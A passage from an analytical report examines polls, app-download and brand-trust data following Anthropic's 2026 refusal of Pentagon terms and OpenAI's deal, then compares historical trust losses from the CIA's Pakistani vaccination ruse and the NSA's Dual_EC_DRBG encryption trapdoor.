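Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support the companies, but the gap between the parties ranged from 15 to 64 percentage points across the three polls. In the ITIF poll, 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans would let companies restrict the use of their models. In the Economist poll, the figures were 64% and 24% (YouGov, 2026). When Change Research described the dispute itself, 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic. Republicans chose Hegseth over Anthropic by 62% to 14%, while independents chose Anthropic by 60% to 17%.

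Timing probably explains part of this. Morning Consult interviewed people for ITIF two days before Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, so Republicans had not yet seen their president take a side so publicly. The questions also differed. Morning Consult asked about companies in general, whereas Change Research named Hegseth, and many voters may well have an opinion of him even if they have none on AI contracts. In the Economist/YouGov poll that week, 29% of Americans had a favorable opinion of Hegseth and 43% an unfavorable one, close to the 31% who sided with him and the 47% who sided with Anthropic. The match could be a coincidence, since the samples were different, but some of Anthropic's support was probably just opposition to Hegseth.

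### How wording and sponsorship shaped the answers

In the ITIF poll, 67% of respondents believed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. Only 53% supported such limits when the alternative was giving the military full access to ensure national security. People readily agree with a statement that sounds responsible, so the 53% figure better indicates how many people would back a company in a real conflict.

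The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but none of the five main poll questions, as the pollsters published or described them, mentions the law. Pollsters instead asked about "full access", "unrestricted access", support for national defense "without conditions" or military use "any way it wants". Many people would probably find "any lawful use" more reasonable than any of these. The Economist/YouGov poll used the phrase "any way it wants", so wording can favor one side even when no advocacy group sponsors the poll.

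The questions from Americans for Responsible Innovation have other weaknesses. In one, respondents could not answer that the government should simply hire another company. Negotiation was the mildest option available, so the 41% who picked it did not necessarily support the company's limits. In another question, the group told people that "some experts warn" of unprecedented government surveillance before asking how concerned they were. In response, 76% said they were at least somewhat concerned, but the warning may have raised that figure.

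Demand Progress asked voters about forcing a company to provide access, which they could oppose without liking the company's rules. Comparing its two questions is more informative. Opposition was 13 points higher when the purpose was to analyze Americans' personal data than when it was to carry out military operations, which suggests that surveillance worried voters more than military use in general.

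Even on surveillance, the wording of a question can greatly change the result. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, of 1,397 adults interviewed by telephone from March 19 to 23, 45% supported the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes" and 44% opposed it. But when Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the government should be allowed to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", 62% said no and 24% said yes. Quinnipiac's question included a reason for the surveillance, while the other question named American citizens as its targets.

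Robbins (2026) describes a March survey of 1,000 Americans by the marketing agency Team Lewis that seems to contradict the other polls. Its respondents approved of labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk by 48% to 24%, while in the ITIF poll 47% called penalizing Anthropic government overreach and 29% called it necessary for national security. A supply chain label may sound like a routine warning to someone who has not followed the news, but the word "penalizing" makes clear that it is a punishment. Still, 61% of Team Lewis's respondents wanted private AI companies to have at least a limited say in decisions about military AI, so they were not firmly on the Pentagon's side.

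Many respondents were forming an opinion on the spot. In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot. Nearly a third of respondents to the Economist/YouGov question were unsure, even though it offered only two positions.

Poll results can depend as much on who is surveyed as on how the question is worded. EMI (2026), a company that supplies participants for online surveys, asked whether people supported AI firms working with the government on national security or defense. Overall, 31% supported it, 32% opposed it and 37% did neither. But support ranged from 22% among participants from one supplier to 42% among those from another. EMI did not publish its sample size, so the 20-point range may be partly noise. The range is still a good reason for caution about small differences between online polls, whose stated margins of error cover only random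 sampling.

EMI's question is also unusual because it is about defense work itself, not a company's right to limit it. Republicans supported the work by 47% to 19%, and Democrats opposed it by 39% to 25%. This roughly fits Siegrist and colleagues' theory of shared values, which would predict that the same contract pleases one group and puts off another.

Sponsorship does not seem to have created the public's preference for letting companies set limits. Companies led by 24 points in the ITIF poll and 19 points in the Economist/YouGov poll. Sponsors had more influence over which questions were asked and which results made the headlines. For example, the headline "Voters Strongly Oppose" overstates the result of a poll in which 53% opposed forced access for military operations.

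### Which military uses people accept

Polls about the dispute mix opinions of Anthropic, Hegseth and Trump with opinions of military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studied opinions of military AI without mentioning any company. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study in January 2026, before Anthropic's public refusal, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, which varied in whether they involved lethal force and how much was left to the machine.

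| | AI supports a decision | A human stays in the loop | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes during combat | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify potential targets for future air strikes | Suggest attack options during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

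The ratings ran from 1 to 7, so the midpoint was 4. (The paper gives it as 3.5 in one place, but its other figures only make sense with 4.) Respondents mostly accepted these uses. Jungherr and colleagues report only one average as below the midpoint, the 3.89 that British respondents gave to the system that destroys enemy units by itself. Respondents in all nine countries rated that system lowest. Non-lethal uses were more popular than lethal ones everywhere, and removing human control reduced support more when the AI could kill.

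Moral objection to autonomous weapons predicted opposition to the fully autonomous lethal system, but it had almost no relationship with support for the six military uses of AI taken together. The strongest predictor of that support was whether people thought AI was good for society. Each extra point on the scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness (willingness to use military force).

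More surprisingly, people who considered AI riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think their own military needs AI because it is powerful and dangerous, though they cannot test this explanation with a single survey. Still, a lab should not assume that people who fear catastrophic risks from AI will object to its defense work.

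The study suggests that most defense work by AI labs is not very controversial unless it involves fully autonomous weapons. Google's examples of its government work, such as logistics and translation, are milder than most of the uses in the survey. Anthropic's intelligence analysis closely resembles the survey's satellite example. A lab that accepts such work but refuses to let its model kill without human control is roughly in line with public opinion.

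Military ties could help a lab's image. In 2019, nearly half of Americans had at least some confidence in the US military to develop AI safely, while more than two-thirds had little or none in Facebook, according to Biometric Update's *Americans trust military and academics over technology companies on responsible AI development*. That advantage may have since disappeared. In a later Morning Consult poll for ITIF, 14% of people said they trusted the military most on AI decisions, and the same share said AI companies.

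A lab can rely on these findings only to a limited extent. Even when the average response is above the midpoint, a large minority may object. Americans may also have become less supportive of using AI in targeting after January, when the war with Iran brought reports of AI-assisted strikes and civilian deaths. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Among the youngest adults, 69% opposed it. Quinnipiac asked about "selecting" targets, which leaves more to the machine than "identifying" potential ones, so part of the difference may again come from the wording.

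None of the six uses involves monitoring a country's own citizens, so the study doesn't show what people think of Anthropic's red line on domestic surveillance. Respondents also judged the uses themselves rather than labs' promises to restrict them. Someone may be comfortable with AI planning evacuation routes but doubt that a lab could stop the army from using the same model in a weapon.

### Company reputations

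The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the companies most on Americans' minds. Anthropic came 15th in 2026 and OpenAI 68th, Axios (2026) reported. OpenAI also ranked 68th in 2024, when it first appeared on the list and had no Pentagon award, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia*. The 2026 ranks are therefore weak evidence that the public rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms or punished OpenAI for accepting them.

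The survey dates are a bigger problem for this reading. The Harris Poll (2026) collected the ratings from February 13 to March 3. Anthropic refused publicly on the 14th of those 19 days, and OpenAI announced its deal the next day. If Harris spread its interviews evenly, about two-thirds of the ratings came before the refusal. Each company had about 325 raters, so only about 100 people would have rated Anthropic afterwards. The published ranking does not separate earlier ratings from later ones, so it cannot show whether either decision changed anyone's mind.

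Harris also let people rate only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, and most Americans know little about Anthropic. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), a Morning Consult study, found that 73% of adults had no opinion of the company in March and April. Anthropic's high rank therefore reflects the views of a fairly small and probably well-informed part of the public.

The partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation did grow. In 2024 its score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher. Its work for the Trump administration may have contributed, but the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X. Harris attributes the general shift to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated wealth, and to the administration's enthusiasm for AI. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. Its dispute with the administration might have kept Democrats'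 opinion of it from falling as their opinion of its rivals did, but testing this would require its partisan gap from before the dispute.

Morning Consult tracks net trust in AI brands, which is the share of people who trust a brand to do the right thing minus the share who don't. The average for ten brands rose from about 6 points in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The decline began months before the Pentagon dispute became public. Laughlin links it to layoffs, deepfakes, and incidents involving chatbots, mental health and privacy.

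Changes in trust in individual labs don't match their defense work either. In the year to April 2026, net trust rose by 6 points for Google's Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic, and fell by 2.2 for OpenAI and 5.5 for xAI. All four companies had won Pentagon awards by the end of July 2025. Gemini gained the most even though Google had dropped its pledge on weapons shortly before this period.

Anthropic and OpenAI had almost the same net trust in March and April, just after they had made opposite choices. Among all adults, 17% trusted Anthropic and 9% distrusted it, compared with 32% and 23% for OpenAI. Of those with an opinion of the company, about 65% trusted Anthropic and about 58% trusted OpenAI. Morning Consult surveys people about these brands every day, but Laughlin's report combines the answers from March and April, so readers cannot tell from these figures whether the dispute caused that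 difference.

### Approval of a stance and belief in a promise

The polls cover several attitudes that are easy to mistake for belief in a lab's safety commitments.

| What the answers measure | Sources | Did people judge a named lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of companies limiting military use | ITIF; Americans for Responsible Innovation; Demand Progress; The Economist/YouGov | No |
| Approval of Anthropic's stance or of its punishment | Change Research; ITIF; Robbins | Yes, Anthropic |
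| Approval of defense work or of particular military uses | EMI; Quinnipiac University Poll; Jungherr and colleagues | No |
| General reputation or trust in a brand | The Harris Poll; Laughlin | Yes |
| Belief that AI companies sincerely want to limit harm | Laughlin | No |
| Belief that a lab will keep a use restriction | None | – |
| Belief that a lab will keep a catastrophic-risk commitment | None | – |

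A group can be more supportive of AI companies' right to restrict military use and still trust those companies less. In the Economist/YouGov poll, Democrats said by 64% to 10% that companies should be able to restrict military use, while Republicans took the military's side by 47% to 24%. But in Morning Consult's tracking for April, Republicans trusted AI brands more, with average net trust of about 18 points, compared with 7.4 among Democrats.

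Many people probably support the companies' limits because they distrust the government. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 61% of respondents had little or no trust in the federal government to avoid abusing AI surveillance tools. A person who fears government surveillance has reason to want a company to resist it, whatever they think of the company. If so, a large majority could support Anthropic's stance even if public confidence in its promises is very low.

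That confidence was low before the dispute began. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government and 43% who trusted independent experts. The result is easier to believe because it is unflattering and Anthropic had little to gain from publishing it.

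The questions in Laughlin's report come closest to measuring belief in safety commitments. In a survey of 1,048 adults on May 6, 13% agreed that US AI companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", and 12% agreed that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. A third thought the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks. These numbers are low, but only 31% agreed with even the most popular positive statement, which was about access to information. Many of those who did not call the companies sincere may have had no opinion.

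In the same survey, three in ten respondents agreed that AI companies' products "have been or will be used for mass surveillance". These respondents presumably doubt that the labs' red lines on use will hold everywhere. But the statement covers all US AI companies and surveillance by anyone, so they could still believe that Anthropic would keep its promise about surveillance of Americans.

Polls from later in the year found more distrust but did not tie it to defense work. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four people thought technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reported that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests. In a second Quinnipiac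 University Poll survey, released on September 30, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Some of those people may doubt the labs' voluntary promises, while others may want the same rules for all companies, including those they trust.

Commentators sometimes link this general distrust to the dispute. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 57% of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. NBC conducted the poll after the standoff, but respondents were judging the technology, so they could have given the same answer whichever lab worked for the Pentagon.

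### The missing experiment

An experiment could separate these attitudes, but nobody appears to have published one that varies a lab's defense ties and measures trust in it. Experiments are fairly uncommon in this field. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 12.4% used survey experiments. They also point out that researchers often use words such as "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the words differ in meaning.

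Experiments on military AI have focused on the technology rather than its suppliers. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, tested how a system's autonomy affected the American public's support for using force, trust in the system and willingness to blame its operators for civilian deaths. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what affects trust in AI for strategic decisions within the US military.

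*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) came closest to the right design. Participants saw 40 short descriptions of imaginary AI companies, the first 13 for practice, that varied in five traits: benevolence, standards, data quality, reliability and transparency. They put the most trust in companies that explained their technology clearly and took account of public feedback. They also trusted companies more for following national or international standards than for following only an internal code. A lab's safety framework is mostly an internal code, and classified work makes a lab harder for outsiders to understand, so both could lower trust. However, none of the descriptions mentioned military customers.

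Researchers could adapt this design fairly easily. They could give everyone the same description of a lab and its safety framework, then randomly assign participants to three groups. One group would read that the lab had accepted a Pentagon contract, another that it had refused one at great expense, and the third would read nothing about defense. Researchers would ask participants whether they approved of the decision and, separately, how likely they thought the lab was to delay a dangerous model while a competitor released one. If a refusal raised approval but left the second answer unchanged, the polls from March would be poor evidence of trust in the labs' other safety commitments.

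## What users did, and what brand tracking shows

On Saturday, February 28, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at about four times Friday's rate, and Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes Claude's surge as a sign that the match Anthropic claims between its mission and its market "may be more real than critical commentators had assumed". Data from the following months support that reading much less than the first weekend did.

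### The first weekend

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day, according to the app-data firm Sensor Tower. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days, so the reaction outlasted the weekend. Sensor Tower did not publish how many people deleted the app.

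A large percentage rise can involve few people if the usual number is low. Suppose an app has 10 million users and 10,000 of them, or 0.1%, delete it on an ordinary day. A 295% rise brings that to 39,500, or about 0.4%. If people then delete the app at three times the usual rate for four days, it loses an extra 80,000 users, or 0.8% of the total. ChatGPT's real numbers are unknown, but Lee put its daily US users only 2% below the previous week's level. Half of casual users also stop using AI apps in any given month, according to Apptopia, another app-data firm, and about a quarter of those who have left come back each month.

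Sensor Tower compares the 295% with a confusing baseline, an average daily change in uninstalls of 9% over the previous 30 days. Uninstalls can't have grown steadily at that rate, because they would have multiplied thirteenfold in a month. Ordinary ups and downs can produce such an average. For example, a 50% rise followed by a fall of one third leaves uninstalls where they started, but the two changes average about 8%. The comparison with the previous month's level is more useful.

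Claude could rank first on Apple's chart and still have fewer downloads than ChatGPT overall. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb of 312,210 downloads for ChatGPT and 185,510 for Claude on Sunday, March 1. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was only fifth on Google's app store on Monday. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time that same day. The download figures are all estimates, and the firms sometimes disagree even about whether downloads rose or fell. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's downloads rose by 3.67% on Sunday, while Sensor Tower estimated that they fell by 5%.

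Users did express anger, though. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on Saturday, and users left more than 5,000 of them on Monday. Digiday also cites scores from Pulsar, a firm that measures how positively people talk about brands online. After the deal, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's loss was more than twice Anthropic's gain. This fits Slovic's view that bad news has more effect than good news, but one pair of scores is weak evidence.

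### Counting the boycott

The largest numbers came from QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT. Early on, more than 17,000 people had signed pledges on its website, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) put the count above 1.5 million by about March 1, and the campaign soon claimed 2.5 million.

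The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* repeated a claim that more than 2.5 million users had already left ChatGPT. But TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced the figure to the campaign's website, which described it as an estimate of people who had "taken action". The campaign had combined website signatures, social media shares and app usage data. The total could include people who shared a post but kept using ChatGPT, and might double-count those who both signed and shared. Because the campaign included usage data, its count is not independent of estimates like Sensor Tower's.

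The organizers later told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, that 4.5 million people had joined through social media and the petition. In the same interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, they estimated that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 cancelled subscriptions. Psst.org did not verify either figure. The cancellations equal about 4% of the people who joined and 0.02% of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February. The 0.02% figure understates the damage, since OpenAI loses more when a subscriber leaves than when a free user does. But the organizers also put the jump in uninstalls at almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's figure, so their estimates may be too high.

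QuitGPT began before the Pentagon deal. Its organizers told Psst.org they started it because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated millions of dollars to a political committee supporting Trump. TechRadar reports that others joined because US immigration authorities were screening résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. The campaign wants OpenAI's executives to stop such donations and the company to refuse mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

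So a person could join without a view on whether OpenAI keeps its promises. The campaign did raise credibility in one complaint, quoted by Futurism, that employees had quit over the "lies, deception and recklessness" of OpenAI's leaders. The demands the organizers listed for Psst.org do not mention testing or withholding dangerous models.

### Did the contract cause the shift?

ChatGPT was losing market share to its rivals well before the deal. Three weeks before it, Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that ChatGPT's share of the app market had fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Apptopia's monthly briefs, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), track each app's share of daily US users among the seven leading chatbot apps. On that measure ChatGPT fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while Gemini rose from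 13% to 25%.

| Share of daily US users | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 45.3% | about 25% | 1.5% |
| February 2026 | 42% | 25% | about 4% |
| March 2026 | 38.7% | about 25% | 10% |
| April 2026 | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT lost about three points between January and February, almost entirely before the deal, and about three more between February and March. If the contract had driven many people away for good, the March fall should have been noticeably steeper. ChatGPT's downloads rose by 8% in March.

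Claude's growth is harder to explain without the dispute. Its daily US users grew by 167% in March. In the April brief, Apptopia's head of research, Tom Grant, called this "a step function, not a trend line". A month earlier, Apptopia had attributed Claude's success largely to better products and advertising for the app. The app ranked 124th on Apple's chart in late January and had climbed roughly 100 places before the week of the refusal, though the last 20 places probably took many more downloads than the first 100. Anthropic had also run its first Super Bowl campaign in February, promising to keep Claude free of advertising, and had just added a memory import feature that made switching easier.

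The United States also began its strikes on Iran on February 28, so some of the people who deleted ChatGPT that Saturday may have been reacting to the war as well as the contract. Switching to Claude would have been an odd way to protest it, because the military was reportedly relying on Claude in the war. Others may have been curious about Anthropic, because most Americans had no opinion of the company and the president's attack on it had just made national news.

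The contract is still the most plausible main cause of the sudden jump in uninstalls and one-star reviews, since neither a slow loss of market share nor a rival's advertising would cause such a jump in a day. It does not explain ChatGPT's loss of market share well, because that share was falling just as fast before the contract. The dispute probably accelerated Claude's growth, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the advertising and new products.

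Many of Claude's new users kept using ChatGPT. According to Apptopia, the share of Claude's mobile users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May, whereas a boycott should have lowered it. In a separate analysis, Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. That figure is an average per daily user, so it excludes anyone who had stopped opening ChatGPT, but it suggests that those who kept both apps used ChatGPT only a little less.

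### Preferences from February to July

YouGov (2026) asks Americans every day which AI tool they most like or prefer using. It compared the February and July answers of people who had used generative AI in the past 30 days. Almost all of February came before the deal.

| Tool | Change in preference, in percentage points | What its maker did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −5.9 | OpenAI signed a classified deal in February |
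| Gemini | +6.8 | Google signed a classified deal in April |
| Copilot | +3.0 | Microsoft signed a classified deal in May |
| Claude | +0.8 | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February |

If people were choosing tools by their makers' military contracts, Claude should have gained the most. Gemini gained more than eight times as much as Claude, although Google's reported terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Google's deal may well have received less attention, and few Gemini users may have known about it, but in that case people were responding to publicity rather than to the terms of the contracts. YouGov connects Gemini's rise with Google's product announcements in May.

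YouGov began tracking these brands only in mid-January, so its data can't show whether preference for ChatGPT was already falling before then. A comparison of two months would also miss any sharp drop in March that had reversed by July.

Preference and use can diverge widely. Preference for Copilot rose while its consumer app lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July, according to Apptopia. Claude's share of daily users roughly quadrupled between February and July, but preference for it hardly changed. One likely reason is that YouGov asks for a single favorite, and many people who use Claude also use ChatGPT.

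Young adults became more willing to consider buying from both sides of the dispute. YouGov's (2026) ranking of brands rising among Gen Z adults in the United States reports the share who would consider buying from each brand. Between the first and second quarters, that share rose from 14.2% to 28.1% for Claude, from 10.1% to 22.1% for OpenAI, and from 16.3% to 25.4% for ChatGPT, which YouGov tracks separately. If the dispute had driven these answers, Claude and OpenAI should have moved in opposite directions. YouGov (2026) also found that Claude's score nearly doubled among young adults in Britain, where a quarrel over the surveillance of Americans presumably mattered less.

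These rises are weak evidence of a lasting change. YouGov picked the fastest risers from more than 2,000 brands, a method that favors temporary jumps. Google Assistant also nearly doubled its score, while Google was replacing it with Gemini. The first quarter includes March, so the comparison isn't a clean before and after. Search Engine Journal calls consideration a "soft, aspirational question" and points to YouGov's figures on preference by generation, in which ChatGPT did best among Gen Z, at 44.4%, against 10.6% for Claude. Yet in June, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described QuitGPT as youth-led.

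### Later figures on users and businesses

Claude kept much of what it had gained. Its share of daily US users reached 16.6% in July and fell to 14.4% in August, by which time Apptopia had added Meta AI to the comparison. Claude's monthly downloads in August were 57% below their March peak, so the rush of new users had ended, but its share was still more than three times what it had been in February.

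ChatGPT's daily users on American phones fell by 12% between January and May, but its user base kept growing worldwide. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview with an OpenAI product lead, puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion by early November. That is a third more than in February. Its market share depends on what is counted. Tech Digest (2026) reported Sensor Tower's figure of 46.4% at the end of May, whereas EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate based on visits to six chatbots in September. ChatGPT's share can therefore fall while its use reaches a record, and neither is much evidence about the boycott's effect.

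Businesses moved toward Anthropic more decisively. Ramp, an expense-management company, tracks which AI vendors its US customers pay. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that the share of these businesses paying Anthropic rose from 16.7% to 19.5% in January, before the dispute became public. By April it had reached 34.4%, passing OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic gained about 15 points in those three months and OpenAI lost fewer than four, so most of the gain probably didn't come from firms dropping OpenAI.

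A later update, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, puts Anthropic at 42.4% and OpenAI at 39.5%. Ramp has changed its method since the spring, so OpenAI's apparent recovery may not be real. Companies choose software for reasons that have little to do with surveillance, such as how well it writes code. In the spring, the designation also gave some of them a reason to avoid Anthropic.

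### What switching says about belief in promises

People use AI products that they don't trust. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, according to Laughlin. The share who do not trust AI at all also rose, from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Downloading Claude is therefore weak evidence that someone trusts Anthropic, let alone that they believe a particular promise the company has made.

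Deleting ChatGPT may be better evidence that users didn't believe OpenAI. The company had announced red lines close to Anthropic's, so anyone who left over surveillance either hadn't heard of them or didn't believe them. Uninstalls rose another 8% on March 3, the day after Altman promised staff a better deal, so his promise didn't immediately end the reaction. But people who objected to all military work, or to Brockman's donation, would have left whether they believed OpenAI or not.

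Claude's new users arrived within days of Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. Digiday suggested that the public was responding to "the fight it can see — not the fine print it can't". No survey tested what these users knew, but the dropped commitment got far less attention than the quarrel with the Pentagon, so probably few of them had noticed it. Those who had evidently didn't mind enough to stay away. Either way, they weren't rewarding Anthropic for a promise to hold back dangerous models.

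A later boycott call did concern catastrophic risk. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published on September 9, Marcus (2026) urged people to give up the technology altogether. He cited a post in which Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic employee who had once defended the commitment to pause, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users in the two months before early November. That doesn't mean its users believed the labs' safety promises, because deleting the app of a lab they thought reckless would have lost them a useful tool without making them safer.

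## What happened to trust in other industries with security ties

The Pentagon signed its first large contracts with AI labs in June and July 2025, too recently to show how defense work affects trust over the long run. Other organizations have asked people to trust their claims about safety or security while also serving the military or an intelligence agency, some of them for decades. Trust fell sharply in some of these cases and barely changed in others. Researchers tend to study such arrangements after a scandal, so these cases are better evidence of how a security tie can damage trust than of how often it does.

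### A vaccination drive as cover for the CIA

In the summer of 2010, the CIA began to suspect that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted to compare DNA from the children living there with DNA from his sister, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who began a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the city in March 2011 without telling the health authorities. The health workers he hired did not know its real purpose. The Guardian exposed the ruse on July 11, two months after US forces killed bin Laden. It is still unclear whether the team obtained any DNA.

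The vaccines were real and, as far as anyone knows, safe. But the Pakistani Taliban had long claimed, falsely, that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilize Muslims, and Afridi gave them a real example of a vaccination campaign used for spying. In June 2012 they cited him in a religious edict warning that polio workers could be spies.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) estimated the effect on vaccination using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that an event affected heavily with the change in places that it affected less. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because vaccination rates change for many reasons. Suppose vaccination falls by 10 percentage points in a heavily affected district and by 3 in a less affected one. The method attributes the extra 7 points to the event.

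A child's exposure depended on date of birth and on the district's support for Islamist parties in the 2008 election. Pakistani parents usually decide about the polio vaccine in a baby's first three months, so the news could affect the decision for children born after July 2011 but came too late for most of those born before March. District support mattered because parents who sympathized with the Taliban were more likely to hear their propaganda and believe it. The sample had 18,795 children from a national household survey, and a vaccination counted only if the interviewer saw it on the child's vaccination card.

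For each standard deviation more Islamist support (a measure of how much districts typically differ), the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points. The shares with a first measles dose and with the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus each fell by 5.4 points. These are drops of 12% to 20%, because only 28% to 45% of children had a recorded dose of each vaccine to begin with. Districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support had a relative decline of 23% to 39% compared with those at the 10th. Polio and combined vaccinations fell by about 3 points more among girls than among boys, which fits the rumor about sterilization. Each standard deviation of support was also associated with 0.83 more polio cases per district, nearly as many as the average district had.

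The study is unusually good evidence that the events changed behavior. Vaccination trends were similar in the two kinds of district before July 2011, and the number of vaccination drives did not diverge afterwards, so a shortage of vaccinators is an unlikely explanation. Parents in districts with more Islamist support also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor.

However, the study cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda that followed. Declines were larger where more people got their news from informal sources such as religious leaders and relatives. Mainstream media had covered the ruse widely, so if the facts alone had caused the declines, they should have been larger among people who relied on those media. Most likely, the Taliban spread a story that the CIA had made believable. The survey also left out the tribal areas, where Taliban boycotts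 and attacks on health workers were worst. And because the method compares districts, it would miss any loss of trust that was equal across the country.

In January 2013 the deans of twelve American public health schools wrote to President Obama to protest, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programs as cover again. But Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that the effect was weaker among children born after mid-2012, before the deans wrote their letter. Vaccinators had begun working with local religious leaders and carrying religious texts that endorsed the vaccines around that time. The timing suggests that people whom parents already trusted did more good than a promise from the government that had deceived them, though the study did not test this directly.

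### A trapdoor in an encryption standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes encryption standards for civilian agencies, and companies around the world adopt them too. The law requires NIST to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which has great expertise in codes. The NSA's uses for that expertise conflict, because it helps protect American communications but also intercepts and decodes other people's.

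Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from random numbers. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate such numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It multiplies a secret number, s, by two public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. It derives its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP. The NSA provided the recommended P and Q.

Anyone who chooses the points can arrange that P = dQ and keep d to themselves. They can then take the output sQ and multiply it by d:

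d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

That is the next secret number, so they can predict everything the generator produces from then on, including other people's keys. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but a computer can easily try the 65,000 or so possibilities for the missing bits. Somebody who sees only P and Q cannot feasibly work out d. This kind of weakness is called a trapdoor.

Researchers noticed the possible trapdoor in 2005, while the standard was still in draft. In 2006 others showed that the generator's output was slightly biased, which should have been enough to disqualify it. Discarding more bits would have fixed the bias and also closed the trapdoor. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. When the security expert Bruce Schneier publicized the possible trapdoor in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans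 to withdraw the generator.

In September 2013, news outlets reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised people not to use Dual_EC_DRBG. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* described the damage to NIST's reputation among cryptographers, but nobody seems to have measured it with a survey. The best quantitative evidence comes from votes on later NSA proposals.

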